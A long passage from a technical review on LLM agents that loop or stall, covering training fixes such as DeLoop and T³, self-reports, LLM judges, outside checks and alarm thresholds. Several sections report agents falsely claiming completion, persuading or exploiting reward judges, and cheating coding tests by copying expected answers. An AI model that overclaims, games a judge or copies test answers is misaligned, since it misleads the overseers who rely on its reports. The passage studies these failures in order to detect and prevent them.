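How much summaries increase looping varies between models. On the tasks long enough to need a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 33.1% with the full history to 61.9% with summaries, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rose only from 40.8% to 47.1%. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of its runs either way.

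Better notes alone would not solve the problem. With summaries on, Qwen3-8B repeated a call that was still in its history word for word in 25.2% of runs. Summaries that listed every action already tried did not help either, and the loop rate with them was 62.7%.

In very small models, the record of a failed call can even encourage repetition. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For a history C, a call a that fails and the resulting error message e, the change in the model's tendency to make the call again is

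log π(a | C, a, e) − log π(a | C),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the call. A useful error message should make this negative, but it was positive for every model. With a choice of four calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The effect was still 83% as large, so most of the increase came from the call's text being in the history, where the model could copy it. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help.

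This seems to contradict the finding that Qwen3-8B repeats a call less when it has a record of it, but the experiments had different starting points. Gumaan inserted mistakes, such as a missing input, that the models would rarely have made themselves. In the CodeGym experiment, the agent had chosen the calls itself, so removing the record recreated the situation in which it had chosen them. Gumaan likewise found that when deleting a failed attempt restores the earlier history, a model that always takes its most probable action makes the same mistake again.

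The copying effect may also be limited to very small models. Qwen3-8B repeated a looping call 15.3% of the time when the original record was in its history and 17.6% when a one-line statement replaced it, so rewording did not help. Chen and colleagues found that having a detector remind the stuck agent not to repeat itself did not help either. Its loop rate was 58.7% with reminders and 57.3% without them. Many deployed detectors begin with a warning of this kind.

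Pipis and colleagues attribute loops in reasoning models to imperfect learning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on text written by a larger model, looped in 30% of its answers when it always chose the most probable next token, while the larger model looped in 4%.

Their explanation begins with a step that is hard to learn. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p and restates a known fact with probability p. If the small model can't tell the correct step from n − 1 other plausible ones, the best it can do in training is to give each of the n steps a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, that is 0.14 for the correct step and 0.3 for restating the fact. A small model that always takes the most probable option will then restate the fact every time, although the larger model it learned from does so only 30% of the time.

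Loops are also more likely because small models tend to make the same error whenever they reach a similar point, and because each repetition of a text makes the next one more probable. Choosing tokens more randomly broke most of the loops, but it didn't teach the small models the steps they were missing, and their answers were still much longer than the large model's.

A loop may also be detectable before it starts. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues measured action entropy, a model's uncertainty about its next action, and found that it began to fall below the level of normal runs tens to hundreds of turns before the first repetition. Software can compare the entropy of the latest turns with that of a sample of normal runs and intervene early, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities.

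Among other interventions, Duan and colleagues tried summarising the agent's history. This reduced the loop rate from 26.7% to 24.5% for one model and from 13.7% to 9.6% for another, the opposite of what happened on CodeGym. A likely reason is that Duan and colleagues summarised the histories of agents at risk of looping, which were already repetitive. On CodeGym, the software summarised every long history, including the useful records in it.

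A detector of repeated calls misses some repetition. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, chat and files responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. The agent's log contains only the call that started such a process, however long it runs.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues' training method, DeLoop, uses an agent's loops as examples of what not to do and its later behaviour as examples of what to do instead.

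1. Run the agent on training tasks and record every call and result.
2. Find each looping action. This is the rejected action, y⁻.
3. Search the rest of the same run for the first action that is neither a looping action nor the same call. This is the preferred action, y⁺. If there isn't one, discard the example.
4. Pair both actions with x, the history just before the looping action.
5. Train the model to make y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻ after the history x.

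In the server task, one pair rejects the repeated search and prefers the agent's own later decision to mark the server as visited. The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training on pairs. It minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where π₀ is the model before training, π is the model during training and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

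The procedure does not depend on whether the agent completed the task, and 82.6% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs. DeLoop therefore trains an agent only on a general progress signal. The table gives the results on CodeGym, with summaries switched on and each model trained on its own loops.

| Model | Loop rate, before and after | Steps per task, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
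|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 19.2 → 15.0 | 49.7% → 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.5 → 5.7 | 17.8% → 19.4% |

After training, all five models looped less and took fewer steps. Success rates rose by six to seven percentage points in three models and hardly changed in the two whose runs became shortest. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models regained most, but not all, of the success they had lost when their histories were summarised. Before training, they had succeeded in 54.0% and 46.7% of tasks with their full histories.

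The effect depends on both actions in each pair. Qwen3-8B still looped in 37.7% of runs when it learned only to imitate the preferred actions, and in 36.1% when the researchers kept the rejected actions but took each preferred action from an unrelated pair.

Blocking repeated calls is simpler than training, but it doesn't change what the agent tries to do. The researchers gave the untrained Qwen3-8B a blocker that refused to execute any repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. Only 5.7% of runs then contained a loop of executed calls. But the agent still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker and 13.6% after training. The blocker barely changed the success rate, which was 25.3% with it and 25.1% without it. This is an imperfect test of whether loops cause failure, because the agent still spent turns on the refused calls.

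### Does less looping mean more progress?

Much of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from taking fewer actions of every kind. The shares Chen and colleagues report imply that looping actions fell from about 3.7 per task to 0.1, which accounts for a third of the ten steps saved. Calls the agent had not made before fell from about 9.7 per task to 4.3, which accounts for half. The rest of the savings came from fewer repeated calls that returned new information.

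The agent also gave its final answer much sooner. The researchers stopped 250 runs just before a looping action and recorded what the agent would do next. Training reduced repeats from 15.6% to 6.0% of next actions, but it raised calls to finish the task from 3.6% to 24.0%. The agent took the recorded way out of the loop no more often after training (19.2%) than before (20.8%). The training pairs may partly explain the earlier final answers. The first different action after a loop is sometimes a final answer, and in one pair, the preferred action is submitting the answer "1" instead of repeating a search.

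Chen and colleagues prove that an agent that can't recognise repeats can avoid them only by acting less. Suppose that every action after the first summary has at least probability δ of being a repeat, given what remains in the agent's history. If the agent averages at most ε repeats per task, it averages at most ε/δ actions after that summary. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, it averages at most two. To stay active, the agent has to get better at telling repeats from new actions, which lowers δ.

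DeLoop improved this ability. Of the calls that the trained agent repeated, 69.8% returned something new, compared with 29.9% before training. Near-duplicate calls also fell from 34.3% to 19.0% of actions, so the agent was not evading the rule by changing its inputs slightly. By contrast, the agent that Dupty and colleagues trained with a penalty on repeated observations wandered when it failed.

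With a higher learning rate, which makes each training update larger, Qwen3-8B looped in only 0.7% of runs. But it also took only 1.6 steps per task, and its success rate fell to 19.3%. An operator who chose between the trained models by loop rate alone would have picked this one.

Success can also rise while loops remain. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other environments, it still looped in 55.3% of CodeGym runs but succeeded in 31.3%. Choosing tokens more randomly, without any training, raised the loop rate to 63.3% and success to 29.3%. Each figure comes from a single set of 300 runs, so chance can easily shift success by two or three points. Even so, neither result fits the idea that loops were the main obstacle.

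A version trained on pairs from CodeGym and other environments succeeded in 30.3% of CodeGym tasks and looped in 10.1%. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated everyday apps, training reduced the loop rate from 73.7% to 40.9%, but success also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, loops fell from 96.5% to 83.5% and success from 3.5% to 1.5%. These losses are small in absolute terms because the untrained model rarely succeeded in either environment. Success rose slightly in two other environments.

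Chen and colleagues reply that shorter runs don't fully explain the reduction in loops. After training, the share of actions that looped fell from 22.3% to 4.1% at steps 5 to 9 and from 32.8% to 7.0% at steps 10 to 14, counting only steps that runs reached. In runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1% to 29.2%. On the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average, both agents solved 30.1%, the trained agent in an average of 2.7 steps and the untrained agent in 13.0.

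The first part of the reply is convincing, although the trained agent's long runs are an unusual minority and may not be comparable to the untrained agent's. The second part shows that finishing early saved a lot of work with little or no loss of accuracy, though the accuracy difference is uncertain by about six points either way. It doesn't show greater progress, because the trained agent solved no more of these tasks than the untrained one and its quick answers were wrong about 70% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, DeLoop mainly reduced the work spent on failed attempts. The case for progress is stronger for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which still took more than eight steps per task and completed more tasks.

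### Cutting training runs where they stall

Another approach is to leave the agent's unproductive steps out of its training. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, did this with a method called T³, for agents that have to ask questions to find a hidden answer. They measure the agent's distance from the answer as

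Ψ = −log b(s*),

where b(s*) is the probability that the agent assigns to the true answer, s*. Ψ falls to 0 when the agent is certain of the truth. Zou and colleagues assume that an agent makes larger errors in updating its beliefs the further it is from the truth. They then prove that beyond some point Ψ no longer falls on average, however many questions the agent asks.

These wasted questions can spoil what the agent learns from the useful ones. In training with a single reward at the end, the software estimates how much each action contributed from what followed it. A good early question can therefore get negative credit if a long stretch of useless ones comes after it. When training gives later steps nearly full weight, the proof finds that this is sure to happen on average if

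κρ > Δ/L,

where Δ is the number of steps between the good question and the stall, L is the length of the useless stretch, ρ is the average drop in b(s*) per stalled step, and κ is how strongly the software's estimates respond to that drop. The longer the stall, the more easily the condition holds.

T³ ends a training run when the set of possible answers has hardly shrunk for k steps in a row. In a game of identifying hidden logic circuits, it ends the run after three questions that rule out no candidate. In a number-guessing game, it ends the run as soon as a guess contradicts earlier feedback. In puzzles with yes-or-no questions, it ends the run after five consecutive replies of "unknown". In two tasks about a person's taste in films, the rule compares the agent's estimate with the true preferences, and so uses the answer itself. Most of these rules measure progress in a way that is specific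 to the task.

The gains were largest where ordinary training had worked badly. Zou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three algorithms. In the number game, T³ raised accuracy from 61.3% to 91.4% with one algorithm but only from 91.6% to 94.0% with another. In film recommendation, the largest gain was from 14.7% to 55.7%. In the yes-or-no puzzles, T³ hardly helped with one of the three algorithms.

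In the puzzles, a general signal worked about as well as a task-specific one. The general rule ignored the replies and ended a run when the embedding of a question had a similarity of more than 0.9 to that of any earlier question. It scored 39.4 for matching the words of the correct explanation, compared with 39.5 for the task-specific rule, which was based on "unknown" replies, and 36.5 when runs were not ended early.

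Part of the benefit may come from shorter training runs. In the circuit game, ending the run with a probability of 10% at each step, regardless of what the agent was doing, raised accuracy from 61.7% to 69.0%. The rule based on three useless questions reached 77.8%, so it also matters when the run ends. Stopping too often hurt accuracy, which fell to 13.2% when the probability was 50% at each step.

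## Asking the agent or another model whether progress is being made

The most widely applicable progress signal is the opinion of a language model that has read the run's transcript. Most other signals require a distance between states, a rule for when two states are the same, or a model of the agent's surroundings. A language model needs only the transcript, so the same model can assess coding, shopping and customer-service agents. It can also recognise repetition when a timestamp changes or an idea is reworded, which many loop detectors miss. This method assumes that the transcript contains the necessary evidence and that the model will use it.

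Most systems that ask a model whether an agent is making progress also tell the model what the task is. Their verdicts are therefore not strictly general progress signals, but nobody has to write a new measure for each task.

### Self-reports, judges and outside checks

An operator can ask the agent whether it is making progress (self-report) or have a second model read the transcript and assess progress (a transcript judge). The operator can also check evidence outside the transcript, for example by looking in a company's database for a refund the agent says it has issued.

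Suppose the agent in the parcel corridor ends every run by saying that it has delivered the parcel, and an ideal judge receives the list of moves and cells.

| Run | Self-report | Judge without the task | Judge with the task | Is the parcel in cell 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (success) | Delivered | Active | Delivered | Yes |
| B (loop) | Delivered | Stuck | Not delivered | No |
| C (wandering) | Delivered | Active | Not delivered | No |
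| D (stall) | Delivered | Stuck | Not delivered | No |

A judge that knows the task gets all four runs right, but only because the agent picks up the parcel automatically and can't lose it. If the agent could drop the parcel without noticing, run A would leave the same record whether or not the parcel arrived. Even an ideal judge would then have to guess, while checking cell 0 would show whether the parcel was there.

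### Judges in use

In *Magentic-One* (2024), one model directs a team of agents. In each round, it answers five questions, including whether the team is repeating itself and whether the team is making progress. A counter goes up whenever the answers indicate a loop or a lack of progress, and once the counter exceeds 2, the directing model makes a new plan. The threshold gives the team a chance to recover from small errors.

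Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a judge in the coding agent Claude Code. The user sets a condition, such as "all tests pass". After each turn, a small model reads the condition and the conversation and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. This model can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. To catch stalls, the software also stops the loop if the agent replies for several turns in a row without using a tool.

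### How reliable self-reports are during a task

Many agent frameworks use the agent's own report to help decide whether a run continues. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested such reports on τ²-bench, where agents help simulated customers. The agent had to end each message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but work remaining, or finished. To find the correct label, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. The first two stages look the same in the state, so the researchers accepted either label until the agent had changed something.

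Eleven models attempted the full set of telecom tasks. Four of them left out the label in about 90% or more of their messages. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always included it. These two models' labels were correct in 91% to 99% of messages before they acted and in 87% to 89% after the task was complete, but in only 6% to 12% of messages in between.

For the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of their wrong mid-task labels were for a stage the agent had already left. These reports understated progress, so a monitor that relied on them would often conclude that a working agent had not started.

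Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, instead had trouble recognizing completion. They were right in 74% to 100% of messages in the middle of a task but only 48% to 64% at completion, where every wrong label named an earlier stage. Some of these errors may come from the word "finished", which an agent may take to mean that the customer's problem is solved. In the benchmark, handing the customer over to a human can also complete a task. A strict parser rejected all of GPT-6 Astra's labels because the model put them inside a wrapper.

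Wang and colleagues also wrote twelve scenarios with fixed histories so they could ask for a report at any point. Six of seven models reported less reliably before the end of the task than at the end, by 29 to 89 percentage points. When models failed in these scenarios, they mostly left out the report or made their next tool call instead. Telling them the true stage of the task did not generally close the gap, so failing to recognise the stage is unlikely to be the main cause.

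False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models when researchers withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, even though the task was as unfinished as before. The models may have been reporting that they had nothing left to do, but the researchers made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which one caused the increase.

Four stages are also a coarse measure of progress. An agent that acts aimlessly after its first change can truthfully report "work remaining" until it runs out of steps, so even perfect labels would not reveal the problem. An operator with access to the model's hidden states could train a probe on them instead of asking the model.

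### Judges and confident language

Agents' final claims are also unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs by eight families of models. The agent ended by falsely claiming to have done something in 45% of the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer can check the result. This fits the idea that outside checks discourage false claims, but telecom is the benchmark's only domain with such a check, and it may differ from airline and retail in other ways.

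Advani then tested whether five language models could tell these false successes from real ones. None reached an AUROC above 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the full task specification. The models rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete, whatever the outcome.

A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. The transcripts therefore contained evidence that the judges had not used. But half of the classifier's alarms were false, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. All five judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

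*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges sometimes reject successful runs because the change, such as a deleted database entry, doesn't appear on the screen. They also accept failed runs that end on a screen resembling the right one or meet only some of the requirements.

### The sign-up experiment

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) compared self-report, a transcript judge and an outside check in one experiment. An agent edited a website to win as many sign-ups as possible. A simulator calculated the probability of signing up from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, page size, the number of steps and text length. It then counted how many of a fixed group of simulated users signed up. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach. It used the same random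 numbers in every cycle of a run, so chance could not make a good change look bad.

In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. The software kept accepted changes on the site and undid the rest. One evaluator relied only on the agent's claim. Another, the judge, was a stronger language model that read the complete files, the differences from the current version and its own earlier verdicts, with instructions to demand evidence and reject by default. The outside check accepted a change only if sign-ups rose. Each evaluator was used in three runs of six cycles. The site began with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

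| Evaluator | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside check | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes reduced sign-ups or left them unchanged. The unhelpful changes that the judge accepted all reduced sign-ups, and the judge also rejected 38% of the real improvements. The outside check scored 0% because of how its rule works, so that figure is not a finding.

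In one run that relied on the agent's claims, three changes to the site, including a clearer page and fewer steps, raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added a line about the site's popularity, an email field and a customer's testimonial, claiming an improvement each time, but sign-ups fell to 91. Once the agent had made the obvious improvements, a plausible change was no longer likely to be a good one.

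The judge's mistakes were also plausible. It accepted a styled banner and a list of benefits that made the page heavier and reduced sign-ups by 23. It could work out the page's size from the files, but the files didn't show how strongly the simulated users would react to that size. People have the same difficulty. Park and Choi cite research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible made no difference or did harm.

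The experiment was a pilot with one agent model, one judge and one simulated website. The judge's figures come from very few cases. Four of the nine changes it accepted were harmful, and it rejected three of the eight real improvements. It accepted five of the eight improvements and four of the ten other changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Park and Choi also chose the simulator's weights, and they claim only that the problem exists, not that it is this large elsewhere.

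They also disclosed that they had changed their definition of an error. Their registered plan counted an accepted change as an error only if it had exactly zero effect. Under that definition, every evaluator had an error rate of zero, because the unhelpful changes the evaluators accepted all reduced sign-ups.

An outside check can also measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed a step that verified new users, the judge objected that this would only add unverified sign-ups. The simulator recorded seven more sign-ups, so the judge's objection counted as a mistake. Real sign-ups also arrive late and vary by chance, so a rule that requires an immediate rise would reject some good changes.

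Park and Choi began the study after watching an agent run a real web service for six weeks. The agent judged its own cycles by whether they produced new analysis, and it accepted all 57 that it evaluated. Over the same period, visits, sign-ups and payments were flat or zero. This is one case without a comparison, but it shows that the problem can occur outside a simulator.

### When the work itself shows success

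As a control, Park and Choi set a task whose success anyone could check from the website's files. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no errors in either direction on this task. Half of the changes accepted by the evaluator that relied on the agent's claims achieved nothing, because it never compared those claims with the requirements. The judge needed the complete files, because an earlier version that received shortened ones had made errors on the same task.

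Judges have done well on coding tasks too. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems and access to the test files, so an agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program. The judge read the problem and the final program, not the whole transcript, and decided whether the agent had cheated. On problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. Reading the code can also reveal shortcuts that running it does not. Three programs passed all the tests, including hidden ones, without solving the problem in general.

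Park and Choi see no conflict with their own results. They explain that a judge can see a copied answer in the program's text but can't see a testimonial's effect on sign-ups in the website's files. This explanation is reasonable, but *EvilGenie* provides only modest support for it. The published percentages imply that the runs used to compare judges included just four clear cases of cheating on the unambiguous problems, and Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in large codebases. They also tested for cheating, not progress, so their judge would be right to pass an honest program that doesn't work.

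Having the evidence in the transcript is necessary, but Advani's results suggest that it is not always enough. Those judges had the complete conversation, including the results of the agent's tool calls, and in one version they also had the task's requirements, but they still performed only slightly better than guessing. Checking five simple requirements on a web page is much easier than working out whether a long conversation left a customer's account in the right state.

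A judge can also collect its own evidence. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge of computer-using agents to inspect the environment before giving a verdict. The reward depends on whether the verdict is correct and whether the judge inspected the environment at least once, so that a lucky guess earns less than a correct verdict that the judge checked. Training compares each verdict with the result of an executable check, so someone still has to define success for the training tasks.

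### Estimating progress in hindsight

Once a run is over, it is easier to tell which steps helped. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RePro, a method that uses this hindsight to train agents to assess their own progress.

The first method was to ask the agent how far along it was. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, two models estimated their progress as a percentage before each action. Their success rates fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one case, one model treated a colour as already selected when it was only available, and put its progress at 80%.

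Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the models first received examples of finished runs with progress estimates made in hindsight. With random percentages and invented reasons in the same examples, success was 57.8% and 45.3%, so the hindsight estimates added about two points.

RePro trains the agent in four steps.

1. The agent estimates its progress p̃_t at each step as it works.
2. When the run is over, the agent reads the whole record and the outcome, and gives a new estimate p_t for every step.
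3. Each step earns β(p_{t+1} − p_t), the rise in the hindsight estimate multiplied by a constant β.
4. The agent also earns the usual reward for completing the task, and a bonus when p̃_t is close to p_t.

Before this training, the agent learns the format from examples that another model has annotated. On WebShop, RePro's average success was higher than that of agents trained with only a prompt to assess progress, by 9.0, 11.6 and 5.8 percentage points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. Part of this gain came from the initial examples. RePro's best results were 5 to 7 points higher than those of agents that had the same examples followed by ordinary training.

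The researchers evaluated the estimates by their discrimination, the average gap between estimates for successful and failed runs at the same step. It was 6.37 percentage points for the smallest model, 31.62 for the middle one and 19.34 for the largest. For the comparison agents it was 1.86, 1.11 and −0.01.

Discrimination can't show that the estimates are correct, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks have no true progress values to compare them with. The model that produces RePro's estimates is already given each run's outcome, so it can create a gap just by giving failed runs lower numbers. If the estimates rose evenly from 0 to 100% in every successful run and from 0 to 50% in every failed one, discrimination would be about 25 points even if the model hadn't assessed any individual steps.

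The estimates for successful runs do look somewhat like this. In the two larger models, a straight line over time fits them almost perfectly (R² of 0.95 and 0.97). The estimates for failed runs are more informative, because they fell at 31% and 20% of steps, compared with almost none in successful runs. But that doesn't show whether they fell at the right steps. An alarm would also have to use p̃_t, the estimate made during the run, but these discrimination figures describe p_t.

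### Rewarding a favourable verdict

A reward for the judge's approval gives an agent two ways to earn more: it can do better work or make bad work look better. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p, and the judge accepts a share a of successes and a share f of failures. The chance of approval is

V = pa + (1 − p)f.

In the sign-up experiment, the judge's a was about 0.63 and its f was 0.40. For an agent that succeeds half the time, raising p by ten percentage points increases V by only 2.3 points, while a more persuasive report that raises f by five points increases V by 2.5 points. The worse the judge is at telling successes from failures, the less an agent gains from real work compared with persuasion. An agent that honestly reported failure would usually gain nothing.

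When Advani rewrote honest reports of failure in a confident style, 20% to 25% of the judges' verdicts changed, and the word-frequency classifier was about equally vulnerable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a single reward at the end of a run doesn't in itself favour exaggeration, but could if reports that look successful earn the reward when the work is incomplete.

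Training experiments show that models learn to exploit judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learned mathematical reasoning with a judge's verdict as its reward. It increasingly produced wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When training included a debate with a second model, the judge's reliability stayed stable.

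A more accurate judge can also help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions and compared each training judge's scores with those of a panel of reference judges. When the training judge agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, its scores rose sharply while the panel's soon levelled off. When it agreed 92% of the time, both sets of scores rose together. These judges could read the whole answer they were scoring, whereas even a more accurate judge of the sign-up website would have had no record of how users responded.

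## Choosing thresholds, combining signals and using them as rewards

To act on a progress signal, an operator has to choose an alarm threshold and decide what the software does when the alarm goes off. Combining several signals might work better than relying on one. The table shows the four corridor runs under five signals. The state is the agent's cell, and for empowerment it also includes the parcel. The alarm in the last column goes off when the same move has led to the same cell three times within ten steps.

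| Run | Displacement efficiency | Distinct cells | Visitation entropy | Ten-step empowerment at the end | Exact-repeat alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (success) | 0 | 6 | 2.55 bits | 3.46 bits | None |
| B (loop) | 0 | 2 | 0.99 bits | 4 bits | Step 5 |
| C (wandering) | 1 | 11 | 3.46 bits | 3.46 bits | None |
| D (stall) | undefined | 1 | 0 bits | 4 bits | Step 3 |

No column puts A alone at the top or the bottom. Distinct cells and entropy both rank the runs in the order C, A, B, D. The repeat alarm and empowerment separate A and C from B and D but not from each other. Displacement efficiency separates A from C, but C gets the better score. A rule that accepted only runs with 3 to 10 distinct cells would select A, but choosing those limits requires knowing where the parcel is and where it has to go.

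Combining columns rules out the loop and the stall. Only A and C reach at least three cells without setting off the repeat alarm. Either condition alone gives the same result, because both measure repetition. To select only A, the operator would also have to require the run to end where it began, which is already part of a task description.

### Testing an alarm

Testing an alarm requires labelled runs. The label can be the run's outcome, preferably determined by a check outside the transcript, because the judge that Park and Choi tested accepted harmful changes. Labels can also mark the steps where the agent was stuck, but then someone has to read the records or insert loops on purpose.

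At a given threshold, the catch rate c is the share of failed runs in which the alarm goes off, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of successful runs in which it does. The remaining 1 − c are missed failures. If a share q of all runs fail, the share of alarms that are correct is

qc / (qc + (1 − q)f).

Suppose an alarm flags 60% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones. If half of all runs fail, 86% of the runs it flags are real failures, but if only one run in ten fails, that share drops to 40%. An alarm that is useful with a weak agent can therefore be a nuisance with a strong one.

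AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but it doesn't show whether the alarm comes early enough to save anything. Tests therefore have to report when the alarm fires, and the detector must use only the information a live monitor would have at that moment. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, rebuilt a published predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.63 a quarter of the way through a run. At a fixed turn, when it had seen about as much of the run, it reached only 0.57. A live monitor can't tell when a quarter of a run has passed, because that depends on the run's final length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

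### Hard tasks and failing runs

An alarm can also score well just by identifying hard tasks. In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, without using anything from the runs themselves. Within each task its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same score.

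The researchers tested several signals together on about 154,000 runs from three public collections that include repeated attempts at the same task. Their predictors used the length of the run so far, message length, error words, repetition, tool variety and the words of the transcript. They trained the predictors on some tasks and tested them on others. The table shows the results for the largest collection, which contains coding runs by three Llama models.

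| What the predictor used | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within the same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the failure rate for that task and model | 0.95 | 0.50 |

More than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the overall AUROC were between runs of different tasks or by different models, so it is of very little use for judging whether a particular run is going wrong. In the second collection, which used a stronger coding model, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first twenty turns. Across the 17 models in the third collection, failures were harder to predict for more capable models. The figure was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest.

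These numbers are discouraging for general signals, especially since the predictors also used other signals. However, the study doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of the other features, and in the first collection the within-task signal grew as runs went on. Waiting longer gives a monitor more data, but stopping a run later saves less computation.

### Stopping at the first repeat

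A threshold sensitive enough to end every run at its first exact repeat would discard many successful runs. In the DeLoop figures from Chen and colleagues, about 57% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained an exact repeat, and 85% of those runs failed, compared with 68% of runs without one. Out of 100 runs, about 57 × 0.15 = 8.6 would succeed despite a repeat and 43 × 0.32 = 13.8 would succeed without one, so this threshold would discard about 38% of all successes.

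The rule would catch 62% of the failures. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is (1 + c − f)/2, where c is the share of failures flagged and f is the share of successes flagged. Here it is 0.62. The calculation is approximate because the loop rate comes from 300 held-out tasks and the failure rates come from 1,500 runs on other tasks.

Just over half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs succeeded, and the same rule would have lowered its success rate from 76% to 58%.

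A safer way to set a threshold is to decide first what share of successful runs the operator is willing to stop by mistake. If that share is 5%, the operator records the highest score from each of a set of successful runs and sets the threshold so that only 5% of those scores exceed it. The operator uses the highest score because a monitor that checks at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 50 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would stop about 40% of successful runs. With only 20 successful runs, 5% is a single run, so the threshold would be very uncertain.

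*Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses predictors trained on the agent's hidden states to stop failing runs early, and divides the permitted loss of successful runs among the early rounds. When 90% of successful runs had to be allowed to finish, its best settings reduced generated tokens by 60% in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and by 55% in WebShop. When the requirement was 95%, the reductions were 45% and 42%. Predictions begin in the first round, and the results of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that predictions this early may mostly reflect the difficulty of the task. If so, an operator could get some of the same savings by not attempting the hardest tasks.

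*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) allows a loss of about 5% of successful coding runs and saves 15% to 20% of all tokens, depending on the model. For the model with the largest saving, 20.4%, a rule based only on how long the run had lasted saved 11.4%, more than half as much.

### Warning, extra help and stopping

A false warning does little harm, but a false request for help costs money, and a false stop ends a run that would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues tried several responses on Qwen3-8B without retraining it.

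| Response | Success rate | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Remind the agent when it is stuck | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Have the agent criticise its own work when it is stuck | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Refuse every repeated call | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| End the run when the agent is stuck | 21.7% | 13.1 |

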